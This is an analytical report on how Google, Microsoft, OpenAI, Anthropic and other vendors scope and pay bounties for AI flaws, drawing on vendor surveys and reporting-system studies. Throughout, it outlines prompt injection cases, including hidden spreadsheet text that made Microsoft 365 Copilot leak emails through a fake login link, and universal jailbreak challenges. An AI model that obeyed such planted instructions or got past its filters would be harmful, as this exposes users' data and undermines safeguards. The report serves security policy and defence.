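Google managers Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett announced the company's dedicated AI programme in October 2025. They called the 2023 extension "a huge success" but acknowledged that the scope of AI rewards had not always been clear, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

Google had handled AI reports through its bounty for product abuse, which was part of the difficulty. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. A security vulnerability needs a fix, but an abuse risk often comes with a useful feature, so Google may keep the feature and add protections against large-scale misuse. An assistant that obeys a stranger's email could fit either category, because it is meant to read email, but sending the contents to a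 stranger is a breach. The programme that Kotsovinos and Flynn announced combined the rewards for abuse and security. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, one panel now reviews each report and pays the highest reward available in either category.

SecurityWeek lists eight kinds of eligible attack. Google pays most for what it calls rogue actions, in which an attack changes a victim's account or data, followed by attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives one of Google's examples of each: a hidden prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that summarises all of a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

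The other six kinds generally earn less. Two of them, stealing a model's parameters and helping a phishing attack, earn at most $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. The phishing category covers only attacks that plant web code on a Google-branded page, and the code must persist, appear to other users without a warning that a user wrote it, and make a convincing lure. The remaining four are lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, other extraction of data, unauthorised use of features that run on Google's servers, and persistent denial of service.

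The reward also depends on the product. Google's flagship tier covers AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications (including Gmail, Drive and Calendar), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The standard tier includes the less central Workspace applications, the coding agent Jules and AI Studio, where developers experiment with Google's models. A third tier covers most other AI features in Google's products.

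Google offers a base reward of $15,000 for a flaw that lets an outsider steal sensitive data through an assistant, whether the flaw is in Gmail, a flagship product, or AI Studio, a standard one. In a third-tier product, the reward is $10,000. For a flaw that lets the outsider change the victim's data, the maximum is $20,000 in the flagship tier and $15,000 in the standard tier. Rewards therefore broadly follow how many people use a product and how sensitive its contents are.

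Google can multiply these base amounts for an outstanding report, up to $30,000, or one and a half times the highest base reward. Researchers have to verify the flaw themselves and show a clear threat in plain language, which discourages people from forwarding unchecked chatbot output.

Google's programme can pay for an indirect prompt injection that has one of the effects it lists. Google's examples of the unlocked door and the stolen email summary are both indirect injections. One that merely made Gemini give the victim a rude answer would probably not qualify. Google does exclude direct injection, in which a user types something that makes the model misbehave in her own session. SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections are out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, which is too broad for prompt injection and conflicts with its own list of eligible attacks, since that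 list includes the effects in both of Google's examples. The mistake is easy to make because "prompt injection" names a method and Google's rewards depend on the result.

### Microsoft's severity scale for AI

Two months before Google did, Microsoft addressed the same uncertainty by changing how it graded flaws. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) added three categories to the existing scale to give outside researchers and Microsoft's engineers a common way to discuss how serious a reported flaw was.

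Inference manipulation means changing a model's answer to a particular request without changing the model itself. Prompt injection is one form of it, but Microsoft counted it as a flaw only if the inserted text substantially changed the model's behaviour, for instance by making it carry out a completely different task.

Model manipulation means tampering with a model during training. A researcher must show that the effect persists in the finished model. Inferential information disclosure means working out something confidential by questioning a model, such as what another user typed or how the model works. Copying the weights from a badly configured storage account is also information theft, but Microsoft already had a category for that.

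A later version of the scale grades prompt injection by what the attacker achieves and whether the victim has to do anything. Microsoft rates a flaw as critical if an attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on her behalf without her doing anything, and as important if she must click at least once. EchoLeak is critical by this standard. SearchLeak, which needed one click, would be only important, but a press report said that Microsoft had given it the highest rating. That rating doesn't necessarily contradict the scale, because Microsoft calls the scale a guideline and also considers how easily someone could exploit a flaw.

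The later scale classifies an injection as a content issue if it only influences what the model writes. In 2023, Microsoft had excluded manipulated answers that only the attacker would see, but assigned higher severity to those shown directly to other users. Greshake and colleagues' attack, which made Bing Chat misreport search results, would have fitted the 2023 description of a more serious flaw. On the later scale, it would count as a security flaw only if it also led to stolen data or a privileged action.

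Microsoft and Google also differ on details that matter to anyone deciding what to report. Google's 2023 criteria allowed payment for extracting a model's standing instructions if these contained something sensitive. Microsoft's later scale excludes this whatever the instructions contain. Google gave "membership inference" as another name for recovering training data. Microsoft uses the term for finding out whether a particular record was in the training data, which it rates as moderate at most. It gives the higher rating of important to reconstructing the record itself if the data is confidential.

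### Microsoft's rewards, from Bing to office software

Microsoft opened its AI bounty in October 2023 with awards of $2,000 to $15,000 for flaws in Bing's AI features. In November 2024, after renaming the assistant Copilot, it raised the range to $4,000 to $30,000. The awards were the same for all three AI categories on its severity scale. For a critical flaw, Microsoft offered $30,000 with a high-quality report, $20,000 with a medium one and $12,000 with a poor one. For an important flaw, it offered between $4,000 and $12,000.

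In February 2025, Microsoft added awards for moderate flaws in Copilot, saying that these flaws could also have significant implications for its security and reliability. At the same time, it began to grade Copilot flaws on its scale for online services. The new awards probably did little for researchers working on prompt injection, because Microsoft's AI scale classed an injection as critical, important or a content issue, never as moderate. The AI flaws that the scale did rate as moderate mostly involved inferring facts about training data, so the awards probably most helped researchers who found conventional web flaws.

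Microsoft's current bounty rules for consumer Copilot, revised on 20 October 2026, offer between $100 and $30,000. The overall maximum is the same as in 2024, but reports of inference manipulation now earn at most $8,000, so the maximum for a prompt injection reported in that category has fallen by almost three-quarters.

Microsoft used the same $8,000 maximum for the versions of Copilot in its office software during its hacking event in February and March 2026. Moderate flaws earned nothing, even though those versions handle people's work documents and email. The amounts below are for high-quality reports.

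| Type of flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Critical | Important |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection, or unsafe handling of incoming data that can let an attacker run code | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Login and access-control flaws, database or command injection, tricking a server into making requests | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Inference manipulation, information disclosure, cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in another user's browser) | $8,000 | $4,000 |

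Microsoft offered the same reward for a critical prompt injection as for critical cross-site scripting, a familiar problem on websites. That was a little over a quarter of its reward for code injection. Google offered a base reward of $15,000 in its flagship tier for using an injection to steal sensitive data.

Comparisons like this depend on how staff classify a report. Someone who uses a prompt injection to steal a document has both manipulated the model and disclosed information. The two categories paid equally in office software, but in consumer Copilot a complete report of critical information disclosure earns $12,000. Microsoft pays only the highest award a report qualifies for, so a researcher who documents the stolen data as well as the injection may earn more.

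### Priorities and motives

Reward tables are good evidence of a vendor's priorities because the vendor has committed to paying the amounts in them. Google and Microsoft both pay most for attacks that harm someone other than the attacker, and normally pay nothing for effects confined to the attacker's own session. Google pays more for changing a victim's data than for stealing it, at least in its flagship products, while Microsoft rates the two as equally severe. The companies also seem to value their models differently. Google said in 2023 that protecting its models from theft was a high priority, but in 2025 it offered at most $5,000 for finding a way to steal one. Microsoft offered up to $30,000 in 2024 for critical flaws in the category that includes model theft.

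The tables are much weaker evidence of motives. Microsoft may have offered less for inference manipulation because prompt injections had become easier to find, so a smaller reward would attract enough reports. It may also have been working on general defences and had less use for individual examples, or have come to regard these flaws as less serious than flaws that let an attacker run code. It may have wanted one table for AI and conventional flaws, or have cared mainly about its reputation. Neither the published amounts nor the vendors' announcements can show which explanation is right.

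Rule changes in 2026 put more emphasis on report quality. Microsoft (2026) replaced its quality levels with two, complete and not complete, for reports submitted from 20 October. A complete report must contain a reliable and minimal demonstration, a technical analysis that includes the root cause as far as possible, and the conditions an attacker would need. Microsoft judges completeness on the first submission, even if the researcher later supplies what was missing. Microsoft said complete reports let its engineers spend less time asking for information.

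This change could be hard on people who report AI flaws. In 2024, a researcher who submitted a poor report of a critical Copilot flaw still earned 40% of the full award, while an incomplete report earns 10% under the current rules. A flaw is hard to demonstrate reliably when the model's responses vary between attempts, and an outsider usually cannot see why the model acted on one sentence but not another. Microsoft requires a root cause only "to the extent possible", which gives its staff some room to allow for these difficulties.

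Google paused product-flaw reports in its open-source bounty, asked researchers to send such findings to its other programmes, and promised an update in early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026).

Another of Google's changes may eventually let outsiders compare its rules with its decisions. Under *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more in its main bounty, which covers Google and Alphabet. It will wait at least 30 days after fixing the flaw and at least a week after issuing the reward, and researchers can remain anonymous. Google wants people and AI agents to learn from good reports, and expects to publish the first ones in early 2027. The policy does not mention the AI programme. If Google applied the same threshold there, a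 report that earned the full base award for showing how to steal sensitive data would qualify in any of the three product tiers.

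## The case for treating AI flaws as ordinary security flaws

Suppose two attackers steal the same list of customers' addresses. One types a database command into a badly written search box, and the other sends an email that makes an AI assistant look up the list and send it out. The customers lose the same data either way. On one view, the company should therefore pay for a report of either attack under the same rules and at the same rates. It can add its AI products to the scope of its existing bounty and doesn't need a separate one.

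On this view, a flaw is judged by its outcome, meaning whether an attack defeated one of the usual aims of security, which are to keep data confidential, systems and data intact, and services available. The alternative is to judge it by its mechanism, meaning how the attack worked and whether it belongs to a recognised type such as prompt injection. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes both positions. The argument for special rules is that a language model follows patterns learned from data, not instructions a programmer wrote, so attacks on it may fall outside what conventional security rules anticipate. On the outcome view, this matters less than whether private data leaked. Engineers still need to know how the attack worked to fix the flaw, but the vendor can decide whether to pay a bounty without classifying the flaw.

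The outcome test also gives a simple reason to exclude some AI output. Piao and colleagues compare AI vendors to the makers of spelling checkers, who aren't expected to stop their software from correcting an abusive letter. A chatbot that writes something false or offensive for its own user has not breached anyone's account or data. The public may reasonably expect the vendor to prevent such output, but this new expectation about harm does not make the output a security flaw.

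Google and Microsoft already apply much of the outcome test, since their AI bounties are mostly for reports of attacks that hurt someone other than the attacker. But they still have separate categories for AI, which a strict believer in the test would consider unnecessary.

### In scope by default

Microsoft came closest to the outcome view in December 2025, when Tom Gallagher, the head of engineering at its security response centre, announced a policy called "in scope by default". Until then, Microsoft had offered bounties for selected products and recognised other valuable reports with points (Microsoft, 2026). If two people found equally serious flaws but only one of the products had a bounty, one person would get money and the other would get points.

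The new policy made critical flaws affecting any of Microsoft's online services eligible for bounties, whoever wrote the faulty code. Microsoft reasoned that attackers do not limit themselves to particular products or care who owns the code, and that flaws often emerge "at the seams" where components meet. Gallagher told Computer Weekly (*Microsoft expands bug bounty scheme to include third-party software*) that a full attack on a modern system often requires a chain of flaws that line up perfectly.

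This reasoning suits embedded AI well, although Gallagher was talking about software in general. If each product has its own list of eligible flaws, a researcher who finds a chain like EchoLeak may struggle to say which product is at fault. A rule based on the effect lets her start from the fact that confidential data has left the company.

Gallagher also told Computer Weekly that Microsoft uses bug reports as warnings about where it may need more security resources. This is a good reason to accept reports about every service. A product without a bounty may attract few reports because nobody gets paid to test it, and the vendor could wrongly conclude that it is secure.

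Despite its broad name, the policy covers only online services, and Microsoft promises to pay regardless of who owns the code only when the flaw is critical. Prompt injection attacks that need even one click normally rate below critical on Microsoft's AI severity scale, so payment for them depends on whether another Microsoft programme covers them.

Microsoft also kept its special rules for AI. It retained the consumer Copilot bounty, which has its own AI categories, and two months later opened the temporary bounty for Copilot in office software. According to ITPro, the policy has brought in more than 300 additional reports, but that count includes flaws in open-source and other companies' software, so it is a poor measure of how the policy has worked for AI.

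### How 264 vendors' rules treat AI flaws

Piao and colleagues provide the best evidence on how common the outcome view is. They merged product lists for nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm, into a list of 264 companies, including developers of large models, makers of generative AI applications and suppliers of tools for building AI. They left out companies that had only added a chatbot to their website.

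The researchers looked for each company's reporting rules in standard security files, on the main bounty platforms and through web searches, and then checked the company's own site. They collected 168 documents. Of the 264 vendors, 40% offered bounties and another 16% had a disclosure policy without payment. A further 21 vendors gave little more than a contact address. The researchers found no reporting channel for the remaining 96, or 36%.

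Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by subject, such as an eligible flaw or a reason for an exclusion. Two of them independently labelled the same random sample of 100 passages and largely agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of them then labelled the rest.

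The study sorts all 264 vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 encourage AI reports and give detailed guidance; 29 add AI to their existing rules; 8 send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | 66 publish their own rules without mentioning AI; 49 use a bounty platform whose forms accept AI reports, but have not updated their own rules |
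| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no reporting channel; 7 refuse AI reports |

The 29 vendors that added AI to their existing rules, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, are the clearest examples of the outcome view in practice. Most of them simply listed AI products as in scope, and 12 listed eligible types of AI flaw, without further explanation. (The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports make 53 that address AI somehow, not 48, so these totals are best treated as approximate.)

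A vendor's lack of specific rules for AI is weak evidence that it holds the outcome view. Piao and colleagues suggest that most vendors seem to hold this view, because 82% have no such rules. But the 82% includes the 96 vendors with no reporting channel, which have no rules for any kind of flaw, and vendors whose rules are too brief to identify any type of flaw. Only 24% of the sample had rules that described conventional flaws and left AI out, and some of those vendors may never have considered the question.

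A vendor with no rules on AI flaws may still accept reports of them. The coding tool Cursor had no such rules, but it fixed a prompt injection that allowed an attacker to run code through its agent. The outcome view predicts this response, since running an attacker's code is a serious breach however the attacker manages it. This is only one example, though, and the study does not measure how often vendors without such rules accept AI reports.

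### Which flaws vendors accept

The researchers also counted how often vendors' rules put each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. They grouped the types by whether the rules described a breach of the system's security, an attack on the model, or a problem with a feature such as text generation.

| Group | Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data access | 9 | 0 |
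| System | Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| System | System integrity | 5 | 1 |
| System | Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| System | Authentication | 2 | 0 |
| System | Resource consumption | 1 | 1 |
| Model | Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model | Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Model | Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Model | Inference | 4 | 1 |
| Model | Adversarial example | 4 | 1 |
| Model | Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Model | Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
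| Feature | Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Feature | Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Feature | Policy violations | 4 | 1 |
| Feature | Hallucination | 1 | 6 |
| Feature | Others | 3 | 4 |

Vendors accepted 29 of 32 mentions in the system group, 40 of 58 in the model group and 25 of 50 in the feature group. Piao and colleagues think this supports the outcome view, because vendors accept an AI flaw most often when they describe it by the security goal it defeats.

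The pattern partly follows from the wording. "Access to another customer's data" is a harm that almost any bounty would cover, while "prompt injection" is only a method. Vendors such as Microsoft pay for some injections but not others, so classing them as "in" or "out" cannot describe their rules properly. The numbers are also small, and model providers account for 60% of the vendors that mentioned AI flaws.

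Vendors' reasons for excluding flaws are perhaps better evidence. Eight said the flaw had too little demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said nobody could reproduce the problem consistently. A vendor could reject a report about a conventional website for any of these reasons. Two vendors said they could not patch the flaw, which is harder to fit into ordinary bounty rules.

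Prices also give the outcome view some support. Only 33 programmes published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Of these, 20 paid the same for AI and conventional flaws, nine generally paid more for AI flaws and four paid less. None of those nine offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional flaws.

A vendor can pay different amounts for AI flaws and other flaws without judging them by their mechanism. Vendors that paid more for AI flaws often classified their AI products as "core assets", and a company may pay more for any flaw in an important product. Piao and colleagues suggest that the four vendors that paid less may have considered AI flaws less harmful or easier to find. If they paid less because they expected less harm, they were also applying the outcome test.

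### Rules and reported incidents

To see whether vendors' rules match the problems AI causes, Piao and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that relies heavily on news reports. They linked about 320 incidents to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of these incidents, misinformation for 15% and privacy breaches for 11%. The vendors' rules focused mainly on technical attacks, and only 5% of vendors accepted reports about discrimination, toxic content or misinformation.

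This does not show that vendors have chosen the wrong flaws. Journalists can easily find a chatbot's offensive answer, but they may never hear about a data leak if the vendor quietly fixes it or nobody notices the attacker. A good security bounty would also keep some incidents out of the database, because the vendor would fix the flaw before anyone exploited it.

The researchers also compared the dates of policy changes with those of the incidents and of 260 papers from four security conferences, and found that the policy changes generally came last. For example, academics published an attack for copying a model in 2016, but Google and Microsoft were the first vendors in the sample to put such attacks in scope, in 2023. The gap was much shorter for flaws specific to language models.

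Piao and colleagues point out that vendors that changed their rules late may already have been accepting reports of AI flaws under their existing terms, or dealing with the flaws through internal testing and private bounties that outsiders cannot see. The sample also favours established AI suppliers, so the figures may not apply to smaller firms that add someone else's model to a simple product.

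### A data leak that earned no bounty

In 2025 the security researcher Adam Logue found a way to steal emails through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack began when a user asked Copilot to summarise a spreadsheet from the attacker. According to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, hidden text in the spreadsheet made Copilot look up recent company emails and put their contents into a link behind a fake login button. If the user clicked the button, the attacker received the emails.

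Logue sent Microsoft a full report on 15 August, after discussing the problem with its security staff at the DEF CON conference. Microsoft had trouble reproducing the attack at first, and Logue supplied videos. Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 8 September and had fixed it by 26 September by removing clickable links from the diagrams Copilot drew. It paid him nothing because its bounties didn't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot. daily.dev's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Arbitrary Data Exfiltration Via Mermaid Diagrams* gives the same reason, but it summarises Logue's blog post, so it isn't independent confirmation.

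Microsoft's rules make the account plausible. Since March 2025, Microsoft had told researchers to use a personal account for its Copilot bounty, which ruled out the office versions. Microsoft also explains that engineers and case managers first reproduce a flaw and assess its severity, and a bounty team then decides whether the report is eligible for payment. Microsoft can therefore agree that a flaw is real, fix it and still pay nothing.

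Supporters of ordinary rules could reasonably cite this case. Microsoft treated the leak as a security flaw even though a language model had caused it. Logue missed out on a bounty because the product he tested was out of scope, and adding it to the scope would have solved the problem without any new theory of AI flaws.

But Microsoft's current rules do not clearly solve it. The *M365 Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, covers the online versions of Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and other office services, but it does not name Microsoft 365 Copilot, and its reward table has no AI categories. Someone who steals data from a listed service can report it simply as information disclosure, for up to $12,000, which fits the outcome view. The programme also covers supporting resources that are core to a listed service, and a researcher might argue that this includes Copilot when it searches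 Outlook.

"In scope by default" might not have helped Logue either. His attack needed the victim to click a button, so it would normally fall short of the critical grade. Microsoft could still have considered the report under its Standard Award Policy, which covers reports that fall outside a particular bounty. Or it might have rejected the report, because its rules normally exclude flaws that require "extensive or unlikely user actions". Microsoft would have had to judge whether clicking an unexpected login button is unlikely.

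Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, a researcher who reports a flaw in a product that the bounty does not yet cover gets nothing, even if Microsoft adds the product later. She can ask for one review of a decision, within 30 days, and the result is final.

### What general rules leave researchers to guess

Even when a product is clearly in scope, general rules can leave a researcher unsure how the vendor will apply them to AI. For example, Microsoft requires a Copilot flaw to be reproducible, but unlike OpenAI's safety bounty, its bounty rules give no minimum success rate, so a researcher cannot tell whether an attack that works only sometimes would qualify.

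Another difficulty is that Microsoft excludes whole categories of flaws for which it is investigating broad mitigations. Its rules for office services give three examples, all conventional web problems, but the equivalent line in its Copilot rules gives none. Prompt injection seems an obvious candidate for a broad mitigation, yet one of Microsoft's reward categories includes it. A researcher might spend weeks on an attack and then learn that Microsoft was already working on the whole category.

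It can also be unclear which company should receive the report. Microsoft's December 2025 policy applies to other companies' code, but under its Copilot rules, researchers should report flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. An outsider who makes Copilot leak a document may not know whether the model or Microsoft's surrounding software is at fault. Piao and colleagues describe this as a wider problem, because many applications rely on another company's model. They recommend that application vendors forward relevant reports to the model's developer or say which AI services they use and where to report flaws in them.

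Experienced bounty hunters may work out what an unclear rule means, or know whom to ask. Newcomers may find this harder, and AI could bring in more of them. Gallagher told Computer Weekly that testing language models does not necessarily require strong technical skills, and that someone who is "savvy with how to talk to someone" could do it. Such a person may not know that the flaw they found counts as information disclosure.

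Vendors can reduce the guesswork by sorting reports themselves. For its temporary office bounty, Microsoft told researchers that if they were unsure where a report belonged, it would send the report to the right programme. This saves researchers some paperwork, but it comes too late to help them decide whether the work is worth doing.

Vendors would do better to keep the outcome test and publish examples of how it applies to AI. Of the nine vendors that most actively encouraged AI reports, eight described eligible flaws or gave examples of them. Google's 2023 criteria largely took this approach. A vendor can publish such examples without believing that AI flaws are fundamentally different, as long as it accepts that outsiders cannot easily predict how it will classify them.

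Piao and colleagues are more cautious. They recommend that vendors without a reporting channel publish at least an email address, and that vendors with unpaid programmes consider paying. They take no position on whether the 45% of vendors that have a channel but never mention AI should clarify their rules, because they think that would require a study of the vendors themselves. They also call for research on how policy design affects what people report and what vendors fix. Without that research, nobody can say how many useful reports a vendor loses by leaving AI out of its rules.

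## The case for rewarding harms that are not security flaws

Under Google's 2023 criteria, a researcher could earn a reward for showing that hidden text in one applicant's CV makes a screening tool reject other applicants. The tool might also reject those applicants without an attack, because it learned a bias in training. The criteria did not clearly cover that bias, although the applicants lose the same jobs either way.

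Some researchers want vendors to accept reports of other harms as well as security flaws. An AI product can mislead, insult or endanger people even when accounts are secure and permissions work as intended, so a programme that covers only security misses much of what goes wrong. Piao and colleagues found a mismatch between reported incidents and vendors' rules, which gives this view some support.

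*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues for accepting reports of harms that are not security flaws. It builds on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others about flaw disclosure by third parties. Citing that paper among other works, it defines a flaw broadly as any conditions or behaviours that let a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. By this definition, a biased screening tool has a flaw even if nobody attacks it and it has not yet hurt anyone.

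Longpre and colleagues start from the fact that developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Outsiders know about more subjects and settings than a company's staff do, and they are independent of it. But a finding helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Longpre's team argues that this often doesn't happen, because people don't report flaws, leave out vital details or tell only one of several affected companies. The team partly blames confusing reporting channels for the many jailbreaks that people post on social media.

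This is a better argument for accepting reports than for paying for them. Microsoft already accepts reports of offensive Copilot output but typically pays nothing for them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many people already look for these flaws for entertainment, and that money would encourage more people to look and to tell the vendor what they find. The essay proposes rewards for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, unless the user was simply careless.

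### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four came from AI developers (two from OpenAI and one each from Google and Anthropic), and the other eight came from security organisations and public databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts in 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers and 14 academics. Some security researchers tested early versions of a new reporting form with real flaws they had already found.

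The study identified five recurring problems:

- Many AI researchers did not know that a suitable channel existed, or could not tell what would happen to a report. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.
- The systems accepted different things and classified them differently. Three of the four developers' forms were for vulnerabilities only, while several public databases took almost anything.
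- The forms asked for very different amounts of information, from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on one run by MITRE, an American research organisation. Most had no standard place for details such as the model's version or the product in which the researcher used it.
- Developers rarely seemed to share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.
- Few systems warned people about evidence that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children, even when a model generated them.

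The missing product details matter for embedded AI, because one model may sit inside many products with different data and functions.

FLARE-AI, the form the researchers built in response, accepts reports of any kind of flaw in any AI system. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions appear next. If the answer to the third is yes, the normal process ends and the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities. Reporters wanted a short form but recipients wanted detail, so the researchers offered up to 30 fields and made only six compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security bodies and databases at once, and the system keeps no copy by default.

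The comparison is good evidence that reporting is confusing, but it doesn't show that a wider scope makes products safer. The researchers have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI brings in more reports or speeds up triage, and they consulted mainly North American and European organisations. They also acknowledge that defining a flaw involves value judgements about how AI should behave. A reporting form with no bounty attached can leave most of those judgements to the recipient, but a vendor that pays bounties has to make them for each report, and a person whose report is rejected goes unpaid even if they disagree with the vendor's judgement.

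### OpenAI's safety bounty

OpenAI partly adopted this wider view in March 2026, when it opened a public bounty for abuse and safety problems, even those that are not security vulnerabilities. It had rejected the idea in 2023 because model safety issues were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure*. The new bounty's rules still reflect much of that reasoning. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a problem must have clear mitigation steps to qualify, and OpenAI will not reward "requests for general product improvements".

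The bounty's first category covers agents, which are AI products that act for the user, for example by operating a web browser. OpenAI accepts reports that a third party's text can reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. It also accepts reports of an agent taking forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or some other potentially harmful action, if the researcher shows that material harm is plausible.

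The other two categories mostly protect the company. One covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including details of how its models reason. The other covers ways to defeat account controls, such as evading a ban or getting past a check for automated use. SecurityWeek reported that researchers can earn up to $7,500 for a serious and consistently reproducible problem.

Much of this is close to ordinary security. An email that makes an agent leak its user's data would also count as a flaw under Google's and Microsoft's rules. The provision for other harmful actions goes further, but ITPro reports that an attacker must be able to abuse the problem. If an agent deleted a user's files because it misunderstood her request, a report of the incident might not qualify, even if the loss was serious.

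OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. It may still reward a flaw outside its categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete remedy. A biased screening tool could directly harm users, but its developer might have no single fix for the bias. Researchers do not have to choose the right bounty program, because OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other.

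### Six successes in ten runs, or two

OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks an agent through a third party's text to succeed at least 50% of the time. If one tester's attack succeeds in six of ten tries and another's in two of ten, only the first appears to qualify, but ten tries are too few to be sure about either.

An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 17% chance of succeeding at least six times in ten independent runs, so the first tester's attack may fall short. She also faces the opposite risk, because if her attack's true rate is 60% and OpenAI's staff repeat it ten times, they have a 17% chance of seeing four successes or fewer. She would be much safer with 60 successes in 100 runs, because an attack with a true rate of 50% does that well only about 3% of the time.

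The second tester's attack probably falls short, since an attack with a 50% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding two or fewer times in ten runs. The tester's attack could still be dangerous. If an attacker sends one victim five messages, the agent reads them all, and each has an independent 20% chance of hijacking it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

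The Effective Altruism Forum essay calls the 50% threshold far too high, because some flaws could do great damage even if they worked only once. It also quotes a fuller version of the programme rules, under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke. The second tester might therefore still be paid, but only if the staff judged the impact to be high.

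A high threshold for an attack's success rate saves staff time. If a researcher reports an attack that works half the time, five failed runs make a false report the more likely explanation, since a genuine attack would fail all five only 3% of the time. For similar confidence, staff need 14 runs for an attack reported to work 20% of the time and 299 for one reported to work 1% of the time. A vendor could accept lower success rates for more serious harms and ask the researcher to submit a log of every run, including the failures.

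### Paid searches for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for reports of one kind of harmful output, under much tighter conditions. Both companies worry that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Someone who got this help in their own session would breach nobody's account but could harm other people.

In August 2025, OpenAI invited people to apply to test GPT-5 against ten questions about biological and chemical safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten answered with a single prompt without setting off the moderation system, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. Accepted applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has since doubled the top reward.

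Anthropic uses its bug bounty programmes to test Constitutional Classifiers, filters that apply a written list of principles about which content to allow. In an early test, Anthropic estimated that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to defeat a prototype. An attack counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Anthropic has since raised the maximum reward from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025), and then to $35,000.

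Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the same filters as Anthropic's most advanced public model. Anthropic scores the answers they obtain on detail and accuracy, and pays on a sliding scale.

A vendor that chooses the questions and the scoring method in advance turns a vague complaint about harmful output into a claim its staff can check, though some judgement remains. Anthropic ran an eight-level challenge that drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams passed every level and earned $55,000 between them. Only one used a universal jailbreak, another used one that HackerOne calls "borderline-universal", and the other two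 needed several separate jailbreaks.

These programmes are also narrow and secretive. They offer no reward for finding a biased or misleading answer, and Anthropic forbids participants from publishing a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has resolved it. Secrecy is easier to justify for biological weapons than for most other harms, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the company grades reports fairly.

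### Google's reply

Google thinks a bounty is the wrong way to address harmful output. It still wants people to report such output, including jailbreaks, but through each product's feedback function, TechRadar reported. According to Google's explanation, quoted by SecurityWeek, the bounty exists to bring reports of security and abuse problems directly to the company and to reward them promptly.

One good report may be enough for an engineer to find and fix a security flaw. The company learns much less from one harmful answer, which may be a rare accident or part of a pattern, and blocking that answer may leave many similar ones. Staff need to look for trends across many examples and then retrain the model. Kotsovinos and Flynn say that in-product feedback records details such as the user's context and the model's version, which Google's safety teams need for diagnosis and for "long-term,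 model-wide safety training". It would be hard to say which of several thousand reports had earned a reward for the eventual improvement.

In its review of the first year, Google gave three further reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but two differently worded prompts may or may not exploit the same weakness. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, which raises the separate question of whether model weaknesses can be repaired at all. Duplicates have since become a bigger burden across Google's reward programmes. Google says in its latest disclosure policy that it receives 15 times as many as in 2023.

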